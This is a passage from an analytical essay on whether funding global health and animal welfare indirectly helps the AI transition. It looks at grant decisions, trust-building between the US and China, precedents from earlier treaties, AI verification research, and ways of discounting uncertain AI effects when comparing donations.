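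The weak version of the claim is reasonable for global health. Health work may make some states slightly more stable, and a donor can count that as a small bonus. Nothing here supports the stronger claim that this bonus is worth more than the lives saved. A donor who ranked health projects only by their effect on the AI transition would also face Lewis's recursive test, and could easily end up funding something other than malaria prevention.

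### Coefficient Giving's two decisions

In 2026 Coefficient Giving made two announcements that people could easily mistake for support for Hinchcliffe's argument. The first, in June, was a call for proposals titled *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI*. It offers $10–30 million in total for work on how AI will affect health and incomes, especially among the world's poor.

The call describes several possible futures. AI might compress decades of medical progress into a few years, so that drug approval and delivery become the main obstacles. It might make it technically possible to end poverty without ensuring that anyone shares the money. It might automate call centres and software outsourcing, closing off a common way for poor countries to grow richer and reducing the tax revenue that pays for their clinics. A grantee might respond by helping a government redesign its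 taxes or cash payments.

In all of these, AI affects health work. Mousa writes that work aimed mainly at catastrophic risks belongs to a different fund. A few of the suggested projects, such as designing an international institution to get AI's benefits to the global poor, could change the AI transition. But designing that institution would be direct AI work, and its effect wouldn't depend on nets or vaccines making governments more peaceful. A donor who wants poorer countries to have a stronger voice on AI could similarly fund one of the call's suggested policy fellowships, instead of funding health programs in the hope that a healthier population will eventually produce more diplomats.

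In the second decision, in July, Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 funding for the charities GiveWell recommends to $1 billion, between 33 and 100 times the budget of the June call. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) explains that the funder expects far more money for such programmes in future, from its main donors and others. It would rather save lives now, while that is cheaper, and help charities grow enough to use the later money. It has also lowered its standard for health grants, and now accepts a cost of about $100 per year of healthy life saved, up from $50.

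The funder gives AI as a secondary reason to spend faster. If the transition goes well, it could make the world so rich that poor countries need much less aid, so a dollar spent on health probably does more good today than it would later. This argument is about when to fund health work for its direct benefits, and the funder doesn't claim that vaccinating children in Congo or fortifying flour in India will help AI go well. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) gives no AI-related reason, and justifies the growth by pointing to unmet needs and cost-effective ways to save lives.

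Someone who held the strongest version of the claim should have objected to the $1 billion. Dalva, a forum user, objected on similar grounds, expecting money spent on AI, biosecurity and a few other causes to do much more good over ten years. Others replied that the funder had much more money to give, partly because of wealth expected from Anthropic, so the grants might take little from those causes. Dalva then became much less opposed. Nobody in the exchange defended the grants by saying that health work improves the AI transition.

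If the violence in 2025 happened because the cuts were sudden, the $1 billion also carries a small risk to stability, because it too could end abruptly. Coefficient Giving calls it a one-off surge and admits that the money it expects to follow may never arrive. The sums are far smaller than American aid was, but a donor who valued health work for its effect on stability would care a lot about how the surge ends.

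### Changing values before AI spreads

Animal welfare work could also affect AI through governments. Hinchcliffe mentions climate targets on one side and food prices on the other. But advocates of the work mostly hope to change values through moral circle expansion, which means getting people to give weight to the interests of more kinds of beings. If concern for animals reaches developers, training data and the law before AI systems make many important decisions, those systems may treat animals better.

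How much this matters depends on whose welfare a donor counts. If AI helps people build fish farms on other planets, a donor who cares about fish could see a catastrophe in what others consider a convenience. Researchers are already trying to launch aquaculture into space, according to *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* (Harris, 2025). The same concern might extend to AI systems, if any of them can suffer.

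An ordinary cage-free campaign can affect AI only if it changes what people think or write and developers then train models on the result. Some advocates now want to design publicity partly to influence the models later trained on it. Harris, who moved from animal advocacy towards AI work, describes more direct methods. Compassion in Machine Learning, an advocacy group, writes artificial training data meant to make models more sympathetic to animals. Others want to add animal welfare to the written principles that companies use in training, or to persuade companies to test how their models handle it.

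So far there is little evidence that any of this works. Anthropic added the welfare of animals and other sentient beings to a list of considerations in the constitution it uses to train Claude. The next generation, Claude 4.6, scored markedly higher than Claude 4.5 on AnimalHarmBench, which tests how models treat animal interests. An advocate who studies such tests first thought the addition might be responsible, but after more research withdrew that explanation and gave more credit to Anthropic's general approach of training models on values. The two generations differ in too many ways for this comparison to show what caused the improvement.

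A proper experiment would train two copies of the same model, one with the line about animals and one without, and then give both long practical tasks that don't mention ethics, such as planning a canteen's menu. A 2025 study of four leading models found that small changes in the format of a question could often reverse which option a model preferred, so kind answers in a questionnaire don't show how a model will act when it orders eggs for the canteen.

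Persuading AI companies to consider animals could cause problems. Harris warns that clumsy lobbying could alienate AI researchers, or make models so insistent about animals that the public turns against them. Beth Barnes of METR points out that if companies start accepting moral instructions from campaigners, every other interest group will want the same. Animal advocates would probably lose that contest to the meat industry.

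### Whether gains for animals would last

In 2025 the animal charity Anima International asked for advice on how transformative AI should change animal advocates' plans. The review it received, about three days' work by two people who mostly study AI, found few known strategies that could predictably help animals after the transition. Its main example was a promise by McDonald's to use only cage-free eggs. After a radical change in the economy, McDonald's might not exist, and people might not farm hens. The reviewers therefore advised counting only the benefits that arrive before such a change, unless advocates have a specific reason to expect the benefits to last beyond it.

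Following this advice greatly reduces the estimated direct benefit of ordinary campaigns. One estimate of Anima's work in Poland assumed that companies' commitments would stay relevant for a median of 37 years. When the reviewers made a rough allowance for AI, the median fell to nine years.

They had several doubts about shaping AI's values instead. Companies may train future systems by quite different methods, so today's changes could disappear. Competition may also matter more than values, as it does for farmers, who can't easily raise prices to treat animals well. And good intentions could backfire. If something cheaper would otherwise replace farming, an AI trained to care about the proper treatment of farmed hens might keep some farms going.

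One commenter thought it too harsh to give almost no weight to anything after the transition. People might still want cheap, familiar food, and even a fully automated McDonald's would have no obvious reason to abandon its egg policy. One reviewer answered that even fairly normal futures will probably be stranger than we imagine. The reviewer was arguing only that nobody should assume a pledge keeps its full value.

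Harris accepts that focusing on quick results is a sensible response to short timelines, but is least optimistic about this approach. Harris thinks ending factory farming before transformative AI arrives would matter far more in the long run, and advocates may lose the chance to do so if they all concentrate on the next few years. Harris would rather they build up skills and savings, prepare for particular technologies, or influence AI developers. For example, they could fight bans on cultivated meat now, in case AI soon makes it cheaper than chicken.

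The disagreement is mostly about how confident we can be that an effect will be good rather than bad. Suppose a project has a 50% chance of getting animal welfare into a company's training rules. If it does, the change has a 10% chance of carrying over to much more powerful systems, and there is a 30% chance that those systems' values determine how animals fare. The project then has a 1.5% chance of mattering. If its influence is 60% likely to be good and 40% likely to be equally bad, the expected gain is 0.3% of everything at stake for animals, which could be more than any cage-free campaign achieves. But at even odds the expected gain is zero. The reviewers reject the idea that huge stakes can justify a project when nobody can explain why it should do more good than harm.

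The reviewers recommended looking for decisions that could lock in bad treatment of animals. For instance, the US government buys surplus farm products, and a law supporting such purchases could keep animal farms running after people had stopped eating the meat. Advocates can explain the effect of repealing such a law in a sentence, and repeal would be worthwhile even if AI progress stalled. However, the reviewers hadn't found a concrete project of this kind that was ready for large sums of money.

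The weak version of the claim therefore holds for some animal work. Concern for animals might improve how AI systems behave, and a donor can give that possibility a little weight. The stronger versions give a donor little reason to fund ordinary cage-free campaigns. They mostly favour projects aimed at AI developers or at laws that could outlast the transition, and these projects are close to direct AI work. Cage-free campaigns can still be justified by their direct benefit, since even a pledge that lasts only nine years keeps hens out of cages during that time.

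## Whether cooperation in other fields makes AI agreements easier

Hinchcliffe's case for global health depends on governments using the room it gives them to make peaceful agreements, including on AI. A more hopeful version of the idea, which doesn't depend on health budgets, is that working together on disease, trade or space might make it easier for the US and China to work together on AI.

Cooperation in other fields might make AI agreements easier in two ways. It can build trust, as each side learns that the other keeps its word. It can also set precedents, leaving negotiators with treaty texts, inspection methods and experienced people to draw on. Precedents can help even if neither side trusts the other. An American diplomat can copy a clause from a treaty that the Soviet Union broke, though the violation would probably make them check the wording more carefully.

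If trust carries over between fields, almost any joint project could make AI agreements easier, including a vaccination campaign. If only precedent carries over, the project has to resemble an AI agreement in a way negotiators can use, and most health and animal projects don't.

### How rivals might come to trust each other

In 1943 the political theorist David Mitrany argued that countries should start with practical tasks such as shipping, railways and disease control, and give each task its own international agency. As people came to rely on these agencies, they would have less reason to fight. The political scientist Ernst Haas revised this view, called functionalism, after studying western Europe in the 1950s. Governments that had pooled coal and steel found that they also needed common rules for transport, and the officials and businesses that gained from pooling pressed for more pooling.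 Haas called this spillover. Mitrany looked for changes in popular support, while Haas and his followers looked for changes in elite attitudes (Niemann and Schmitter 2009).

Neither theory gives much reason to expect the vaccination campaign to make AI agreements easier. Cooperation on coal spilled over into transport because steelworks need railways, but vaccinating children doesn't create a need to inspect data centres. The European governments were also allies, with a shared court and a shared enemy. Haas himself later called the spillover theory obsolescent.

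Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) gives an account that fits rivals better. States can reassure each other through costly signals, which are actions that only a trustworthy state would risk. If an untrustworthy state would also have cooperated, cooperating is not evidence that a state is trustworthy.

A simple game shows how costly the signal has to be. Each of two states is either benign or hostile, and only the state itself knows which. They meet twice, and in each round both choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or cheat. The points below come from Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*:

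| Outcome for a state | If it is benign | If it is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It cheats a cooperator | 1 | 2 |
| It cooperates with a cheat | −1 | −1 |
| Both cheat | 0 | 0 |

First-round points count α times as much as second-round points, so α measures how important the first project is compared with the main one. Let t be the starting level of trust, which is the probability each state gives to the other being benign. Suppose cooperating in the first round would convince a benign rival to cooperate in the second.

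A hostile state then loses α by cooperating in the first round, whatever its rival does. In return it has a chance t of cheating a trusting rival in the second round, which is worth 2 points. So it cheats immediately if α is greater than 2t. A benign state gains α by cooperating with a benign rival and loses α by cooperating with a hostile one, and it has a chance t of earning 2 points later. It will take the risk if (1 − 2t)α is less than 2t. First-round cooperation is proof of good intentions only between those two limits:

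| Starting trust | Smallest first project that proves anything | Largest that a benign state will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% of the main one | 25% |
| 20% | 40% | 67% |
| 30% | 60% | 150% |

The percentages depend on the points chosen, but the pattern is general. If the first project matters too little, a hostile state has good reason to cooperate at first and cheat later. If it matters too much, even a benign state will refuse. If benign states join vaccination campaigns 95% of the time and hostile ones 90% of the time, seeing a rival join raises trust from 20% to only 21%. If 60% of benign states would scrap their best missiles but only 5% of hostile ones would, scrapping them raises trust from 20% to 75%. Likewise, Mikhail Gorbachev's speeches about peace were weak evidence of Soviet intentions in the 1980s, but withdrawing troops from Afghanistan and eastern Europe was much stronger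 evidence.

Real people don't trust each other as readily as the theory implies. When Yoder and Haynes ran the game in a laboratory, benign players did recognise each other best when the first round's stakes were moderate. But even then they remained quite unsure of each other, and pairs of benign players often failed to cooperate. Low starting trust also did lasting damage, although in theory players can overcome it by starting with smaller stakes.

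Costly signals may also fail to persuade the people who most need reassurance. *Price of Peace* (2020) describes two survey experiments with Americans about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The signals mostly persuaded people who needed reassurance least, which drove opinions further apart. A Chinese concession on AI might similarly reassure Americans who already wanted talks but not the sceptics.

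### Smallpox, Soyuz and the test ban

The campaign against smallpox is a widely admired example of Cold War cooperation. The Soviet Union proposed eradicating the disease in 1958 and donated well over a billion doses of vaccine. The US supplied money and staff, and an American doctor led the intensified campaign that began in 1967, when smallpox was killing about two million people a year. The last natural case was in 1977.

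In the same decade, the Soviet Union built a huge secret bioweapons programme, in breach of a treaty it had signed in 1972. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme who later moved to the US, wrote that a Soviet team sent to India to help eradicate smallpox brought home a particularly virulent strain, which the programme turned into a weapon. Eradication made that weapon more dangerous, because countries stopped vaccinating people.

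We would expect this from the game. The Soviet Union wanted to stop travellers bringing smallpox across its borders, and helping to eradicate the disease required no military sacrifice, so even a hostile government had good reason to join. The campaign's direct benefit was enormous, but Soviet participation did not show what was happening in Soviet laboratories.

In July 1975, American and Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit and their crews shook hands. The Apollo–Soyuz flight failed to build trust between the two countries. Within months they were backing opposite sides in Angola's civil war. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, and the US let their space agreement lapse in 1982. The flight did set a useful precedent, although nobody used it much for twenty years. Engineers had designed a new docking mechanism for it, and later versions joined the American space shuttle to Russia's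 Mir station in 1995 and then helped to connect the International Space Station.

The agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union from 1963 to 1972 are the optimists' best evidence. The two countries set up a hotline in 1963 and banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere a few weeks later. They then agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit (1967), to limit their spread to other countries (1968) and to warn each other about nuclear accidents (1971). In 1972 they agreed on rules to prevent naval incidents and on the first limits on their long-range missiles and missile defences. The stakes generally rose over time, much as they should under a theory of gradual reassurance.

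There are other explanations besides trust. The Cuban missile crisis badly frightened both governments in 1962. By 1972 satellites could count missile silos without anyone's permission, and the Soviet arsenal had grown large enough for Moscow to accept a limit. Nearly all these agreements also concerned weapons, so they support starting small within a field but are little evidence that cooperation on disease leads to cooperation on missiles.

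Researchers have studied spillover most systematically in environmental peacebuilding, which uses cooperation over shared rivers, parks or pollution to improve relations between enemies. The political scientist Tobias Ide compared rival states and found that environmental agreements can help them reconcile, but only alongside other conditions, such as stability at home and a reconciliation that has already begun. If relations have to be improving already, it's hard to know how much the agreement contributed. India and Pakistan have fought three wars since signing a treaty on sharing the Indus rivers in 1960. The treaty stayed in force through all three, but India suspended it in 2025 after a terrorist attack in Kashmir.

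There is better evidence that a dispute in one field stops cooperation in another. China met with the US on nuclear arms control in November 2023, then declined to continue the talks because of American arms transfers to Taiwan, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The US broke off nuclear talks with Russia after Russia invaded Ukraine. After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, China cancelled several sets of military talks and suspended talks on climate change.

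This comparison may exaggerate the difference, because dramatic breaks are easier to notice than a slow growth in goodwill. But governments have a reason to behave this way, since cancelling a meeting shows anger visibly and does them little harm. An AI agreement that depends on good relations in other fields would be vulnerable to the next crisis over Taiwan.

### What older treaties offer AI negotiators

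Past cooperation has helped later agreements more by giving negotiators a model to copy than by building trust, provided that the model dealt with a similar problem. People who work on AI treaties often cite nuclear arms control, the satellite organisation INTELSAT and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as precedents.

| Model | What AI negotiators could reuse | Where the comparison fails |
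|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arms control | Inspections, data exchanges, hotlines | Anyone can copy a model, but not a missile |
| INTELSAT | Shared ownership, with votes weighted by investment | It began without the main rival |
| Montreal Protocol | Trade limits on outsiders, rules that members can tighten | AI has no cheap substitute |

Nuclear arms control offers the most examples, because it dealt with rivals who expected each other to cheat. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) collects several. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists tested ways of measuring nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The two governments had signed a limit on underground tests in 1974 but hadn't ratified it, partly because they disagreed about how to measure the explosions. They ratified it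 in 1990.

The Open Skies Treaty allowed countries to fly unarmed planes over each other's territory, using only approved sensors with a fixed resolution. An AI agreement could restrict inspectors in a similar way, for example by letting them measure how much computing power a data centre had used without seeing what the company had trained there.

In the early 1960s, the US also shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. The US stood to benefit from fewer Soviet accidents, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. A company or government that found a reliable way to stop AI systems copying themselves might have a similar reason to give it away.

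People who know how to verify arms treaties are harder to replace than the treaty texts. New START, which set the last binding limits on American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired earlier this year (Averre, 2026, *Trump's Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem*). Inspections under it had stopped in 2020. Former inspectors could advise on AI verification now, but fewer will be available each year.

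INTELSAT shows how a country with a technological lead might share it. Eleven countries founded it in 1964 to run communications satellites together. Votes depended on investment, and the American company that managed the system began with a share of about 61%, which fell as other members used the network more. A joint AI project could attract American allies on similar terms. But the Soviet Union stayed out and set up its own satellite organisation, so INTELSAT is a poor guide to an agreement with China.

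The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is probably the most successful environmental treaty, but its example badly misled climate negotiators. Governments agreed on a general framework for protecting the ozone layer in 1985 and added binding cuts two years later. Climate negotiators followed the same order, with a framework in 1992 and binding targets for rich countries in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. Both protocols also placed lighter obligations on poorer countries.

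Climate negotiators copied the sequence of the ozone agreements without many of the incentives that had made it work. Fairly few companies made the chemicals that destroy ozone, and they were developing substitutes. American officials estimated that cutting those chemicals would benefit the US by many times the cost, even if no other country joined in. Members of the ozone agreement could also restrict trade with countries that stayed out. Fossil fuels, by contrast, powered nearly the whole economy, most of the benefit of cutting them went to other countries, and Kyoto had no comparable trade penalties. The US Senate had voted 95–0 against any agreement that exempted developing countries from cuts, and the US never ratified Kyoto.

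The ozone treaty did eventually help the climate. In 2016 its members agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, powerful greenhouse gases that had replaced ozone-depleting chemicals in refrigerators and air conditioners. The phase-down could avoid up to half a degree of warming by 2100. The precedent carried over because the agreement involved the same industry, officials and trade rules.

AI resembles both cases. As with ozone-depleting chemicals, only a few companies can make the most advanced chips or train the leading models. But AI is becoming useful in almost every industry, and a country that limits its use of AI can't buy a harmless substitute. A negotiator who copies the Montreal Protocol should therefore start with its trade rules and check whether they would work for chips, since a framework agreement by itself gives a country little reason to comply.

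Under a more recent text, the World Health Organization's pandemic agreement of May 2025, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to the organisation during a pandemic. Someone drafting rules for sharing AI's benefits could adapt that clause. But governments left the hardest part, the details of sharing pathogens and the resulting products, to a later annex. The US took no part in adopting the agreement, so it can't have built much trust between the US and China.

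### Tracing the US–China talks on AI

In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues describe them as also agreeing to avoid building AI into nuclear command systems, but the White House's published summary includes only human control of the decision. China had by then stopped its nuclear arms talks with the US, so the leaders took their first notable step on AI and nuclear weapons while cooperation in the nearest field was stalled. This is some evidence against the theory that trust has to come first.

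After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China announced a dialogue between the two governments on AI. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. He kept export controls on chips out of the proposal. Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted when Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) was written, but the two presidents approved the system in Washington later that week. Other outcomes of their summit included steps on tariffs, coal, fentanyl and communication between the two militaries (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

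There is some evidence that cooperation on trade made the AI channel possible. Chinese and US officials discussed AI during their consultations on economic and trade issues, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), and Bessent dealt with both subjects. In process tracing, this counts as passing a hoop test, which keeps the trade explanation plausible but doesn't confirm it. Nobody has published direct evidence, such as a memo showing that progress on tariffs persuaded either side to accept the channel.

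Fear explains the timing at least as well. Elmgren and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, think the limited release of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was unusually good at hacking, changed the Trump administration's approach to AI risk and worried Chinese experts. President Xi had separately warned about losing control of technology. If both governments feared the same thing, they had a reason to talk even without trusting each other, as Washington and Moscow did after the Cuban missile crisis. The trade talks probably made talking about AI easier by providing meetings and negotiators who already knew each other.

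Their behaviour since then doesn't suggest much trust. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump had said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. But on 16 November the US tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad.

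Three days later, the presidents met in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should always be involved in major military actions that use AI, according to Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither side announced any way of checking, so a government that planned to break this promise would still have been happy to make it. Letting the other side inspect a military AI system would be far better evidence that a government intended to keep its promise, but it is also far less likely to happen.

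Farm trade has the same weakness as a way to build trust. George Chen, a consultant quoted in Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026), suggests that the two countries could build mutual trust by starting with something relatively easy, such as agriculture. But a government with bad intentions on AI would still want to buy soybeans, so its purchases are little evidence of good intentions. The trade may still be worthwhile for farmers and useful for keeping officials in contact.

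The influence of nuclear precedent is clearer, at least in the proposals. Before the 2026 agreement, an article in Lawfare argued for an AI hotline. Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department could run the American end of an AI channel, partly because of its experience with the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which exchanges arms control notices with other countries. China's foreign ministry has a similar overlap, since the head of its arms control department also coordinates its work on AI.

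A hotline that works for one pair of rivals may go unanswered between another. War on the Rocks reports that Washington and Moscow used their hotline dozens of times, and that its success led other rivals to set up their own. The US and China agreed on a presidential phone link in 1998, but China didn't answer it after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001. A separate line between the two defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice for a call, so it would be useless if AI agents were attacking banks. Crisis Group thinks such arrangements have still helped to keep relations stable, but it also thinks the two countries have unequal interests in reducing risk.

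Elmgren and Koh make some sensible proposals for a U.S.–China channel on AI incidents. They want civilian agencies to run it, because governments cut military contacts first, and they want officials to use it routinely so that a call in a crisis isn't unusual. They would limit it to technical facts about incidents such as malfunctions and stolen models, and discuss blame in other meetings. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes regular talks based partly on a 1998 agreement between the two countries' militaries on safety at sea, which itself drew on the American–Soviet naval agreement of 1972. This history shows that one pair of rivals can build on another pair's agreement. But political disputes can still interrupt such talks, as when China cancelled the maritime talks, among others, after Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022.

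The nuclear talks have only just restarted. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, the US, China and Russia announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association points out that their joint statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals. The AI channel came about two months earlier, so an optimist could as easily argue that the AI talks are helping the nuclear ones.

### Starting with AI itself

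If trust carries over so poorly, donors who want AI agreements might do better to fund cooperation on AI directly. Bucknall and colleagues ask which technical safety topics rivals could share without helping each other too much. They consider four dangers: that joint work advances AI everywhere, that it helps the rival catch up, that it exposes secrets, and that it gives someone a chance to do harm. The main worries for each topic are roughly these:

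| Topic | Example | Main worry |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proving how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors learn about security systems, or a rival hides a flaw in the tool |
| Protocols | A shared definition of an AI incident | Governments push standards that favour their own companies |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster for safety research | A rival uses it to build dangerous systems |
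| Evaluations | Joint tests of a model's ability to hack | Testers reveal secrets, or ways to get more out of a model |

Rivals would probably find it easier to cooperate on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations, though this isn't advice to avoid the harder topics. Developing a verification tool openly would reduce the risk of hidden flaws, especially with large rewards for anyone who finds one. For evaluations, a rival could start with tests for false or biased answers, which reveal much less than tests for hacking. These judgements rest on reasoning and a few examples, so they could be wrong about a particular project.

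The incident channel fits this advice well, since it mostly needs shared definitions and reporting procedures. Bessent's plan to exchange methods for testing advanced models is riskier. Some tests draw out a model's most dangerous capabilities, and the same techniques could make a rival's models more capable.

The Oxford study looks for topics that are safe to share. Under Kydd's theory, though, cooperating on a topic reveals nothing about a government's intentions if a hostile government would lose nothing by doing the same. Agreeing on the definition of an AI incident is therefore a poor way to build trust, but it is still worth doing because both sides need the definition before they can report incidents to each other.

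Verification research avoids much of this problem, because a government that can check how a rival uses its chips has less need to trust the rival's intentions. If the method later allows inspectors into large data centres, accepting them would also be a credible sign of good intentions, since a government planning a secret training run would risk being caught.

Verification research can lead to an AI agreement through far fewer uncertain steps than a health project can. Suppose a joint US–Chinese malaria project has a 50% chance of going well, and success would raise the chance of an AI agreement by 0.1 percentage points. Its expected contribution is 0.05 points. Suppose verification research costing the same amount has only a 10% chance of producing a usable method, but such a method would raise the chance of an agreement by 2 points. Its expected contribution is 0.2 points, four times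 as much. To match that, the malaria project's success would have to raise the chance of an agreement by 0.4 points, and the history of smallpox gives no reason to expect an effect that large.

Neither project would produce much before Trump and Xi next meet, in Miami in mid-December. The old treaties and many of the people who negotiated them or inspected compliance are already available. A donor could pay some of these people to work with AI engineers on a draft inspection procedure within months, while a new health partnership would probably still be hiring staff.

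## Rules for weighing AI effects against direct benefits

A donor choosing between a malaria partnership and research on verifying AI treaties still has to decide how much the children treated for malaria should count. There are at least five rules the donor could follow:

- Choose by AI effects alone.
- Add AI effects to direct benefits.
- Add AI effects to direct benefits after discounting them for weak evidence.
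- Choose by direct benefit, and use AI effects only to break ties.
- Keep separate budgets for the two aims.

Suppose three projects cost the same, and we score their direct benefits and AI effects in the same units, such as expected lives saved. All the scores are invented. Reliability is the share of an AI score that we should expect to be real, given how weak the evidence is. Biosurveillance has the highest reliability because it has fewer steps and engineers can test most of them.

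| Project | Direct benefit | AI effect | Reliability | Raw sum | Discounted AI effect | Discounted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets | 100 | 2 | 0.1 | 102 | 0.2 | 100.2 |
| Biosurveillance | 40 | 60 | 0.5 | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| Ministry training | 20 | 90 | 0.1 | 110 | 9 | 29 |

Ministry training ranks first on raw AI effect alone. It also ranks first when direct benefit is added to raw AI effect, but only by 110 to 102. If AI effects are discounted, biosurveillance ranks first on AI effect alone, and bednets rank first on the sum. Bednets also rank first if AI effects only break ties, because no other project comes close on direct benefit. A donor with separate budgets for direct benefit and AI effects spends the first on bednets and the second on ministry training, or on biosurveillance if the AI scores are discounted.

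The discounted sum favours bednets only for donors who put a fairly modest value on the future. At the current estimate of the value at stake in the AI transition, training would need a reliability of about 0.89 to overtake bednets, and biosurveillance couldn't overtake them even with a reliability of 1. But if we thought that value was slightly more than twice as large, biosurveillance would win. Counting 10 trillion future lives instead of the 8.2 billion people alive today would multiply the AI scores by about 1,200, and biosurveillance would then beat bednets by more than 100 to one.

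Using AI effects only to break ties suits a donor who claims just that health work helps the transition a bit. Exact ties are rare, so the donor has to decide how close counts as a tie. Suppose projects within 10% of each other are tied, and three projects have direct benefits of 100, 92 and 84, with AI effects that rise as the direct benefits fall. The donor would then choose the second over the first and the third over the second for their AI effects, but the first over the third for its direct benefit. The donor can avoid this cycle by comparing each project only with the one that has the largest direct benefit.

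### Discounting for weak evidence

Multiplying by reliability has a statistical justification. Treat each AI score as the true effect plus an error, and suppose that both follow bell curves centred on zero. Our best guess at the true effect is then the score multiplied by

reliability = variance of true effects ÷ (variance of true effects + variance of errors)

The typical error is three times as large as the typical true effect when reliability is 0.1, and the same size when reliability is 0.5.

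The discount matters most for the project that looks best, because a project can top a list of rough estimates either by being good or because its estimate is too high by chance. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. If we scored 100 projects with a reliability of 0.1 and chose the highest, we should expect it to deliver a tenth of its apparent advantage. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, by a former analyst who led work on GiveWell's main cost-effectiveness models, argues that effective altruists underestimate the problems with their methods for setting priorities.

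A donor could estimate reliability by asking two teams to score the same projects without talking to each other. If their errors are independent, the correlation between their scores is the reliability. But both teams would probably have read the same forum posts and so share some errors, which would make the correlation overstate reliability.

The donor also has to avoid discounting twice. If the 90 for ministry training already allows for the chance that training does nothing or backfires, multiplying it by 0.1 counts some of that doubt again. The formula pulls scores towards zero only because we assumed that the average project has no AI effect. If the average were 30, bednets' AI score would rise to 27.2 after the adjustment. Bednets would still have the highest total in this example, but a donor with good evidence about similar projects should use their average instead of zero.

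### AI in the Cross-Cause Fund

Rethink Priorities divides donations to its Cross-Cause Fund using a working model that compares causes. The money goes to eight existing funds covering global health, animal welfare, AI safety, biosecurity and nuclear weapons. Webster's *Cross-Cause Fund* reports that the fund had distributed more than $700,000 by the end of its first round.

When Rethink Priorities (2026) announced the fund in May, the model included an "AI-risk discount". For example, under a worldview that included a 40% chance of an AI catastrophe soon, the discount would take 40% off the score of every fund outside AI safety. A worldview here is a set of moral and factual assumptions, such as how much a hen's suffering matters and how much risk to accept.

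The default discount was 40%. One forum user was sceptical about giving 46% of the money to ordinary animal welfare work when AI might make that work pointless. Marcus Davis, the chief executive of Rethink Priorities, replied that the discount was meant to cover that possibility as well as extinction. He had chosen the figure after informally asking several people who work on AI or on comparing causes, including some at AI companies. He described it as an approximation that wasn't based on a rigorous model.

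Davis said that raising the discount to 90% would move little extra money to AI and would reduce the total for catastrophic risks, because the discount also applied to biosecurity and nuclear work. That was a flaw, since AI may make biosecurity more valuable. Davis could imagine later versions giving those two fields a different discount.

The fund seems to have replaced the blanket discount since then. Webster's report on the first round still describes it, but Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* describes a separate multiplier for each fund, with extinction risk modelled elsewhere. A multiplier below 1 means AI is expected to make the fund less cost-effective, and one above 1 means the opposite. The page doesn't list the values, so some funds may still have a multiplier of 0.6, which would be equivalent to the old discount.

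Separate multipliers can change the ranking a lot. If AI tripled the chance of an outbreak, biosurveillance's direct benefit in the invented table would rise from 40 to 120. Biosurveillance would then rank above bednets and training under every rule except choosing by raw AI effects.

However, these multipliers measure how AI affects health and animal work, while Hinchcliffe's argument is about how that work affects AI. The model doesn't count effects on AI. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* says that it leaves out flow-through effects, which the organisation hopes to add. Health funds get credit for years of life, less disability and higher incomes, and animal funds for less suffering. Only funds that work on catastrophic risks get credit for preventing catastrophes. If we scored the three invented projects the same way, bednets and ministry training would both get an AI score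 of zero.

Leaving these effects out is defensible for now. Davis wants to include secondary effects eventually, but without favouring causes that happen to have data on such effects or letting very uncertain effects dominate every result. Still, the omission means donors can't cite the fund's allocation as evidence for or against Hinchcliffe's argument.

### When discounts meet enormous numbers

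The model does discount uncertain effects in other ways. Each worldview has two factors between 0 and 1 for each of six periods, from the first five years to more than 500 years ahead. The wash-out factor allows for effects that fade, or for a smaller future than the model assumes, and the cluelessness factor allows for the possibility that our guesses about whether effects are good or bad are arbitrary.

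These factors depend on when an effect arrives, so they can't replace the reliability column. If ministry training improved an AI treaty in 2030, the benefit could count in full under a worldview because it came soon, even though the evidence for it was poor. Anyone adding AI effects to the model would also need to discount each effect for the length and quality of its causal chain.

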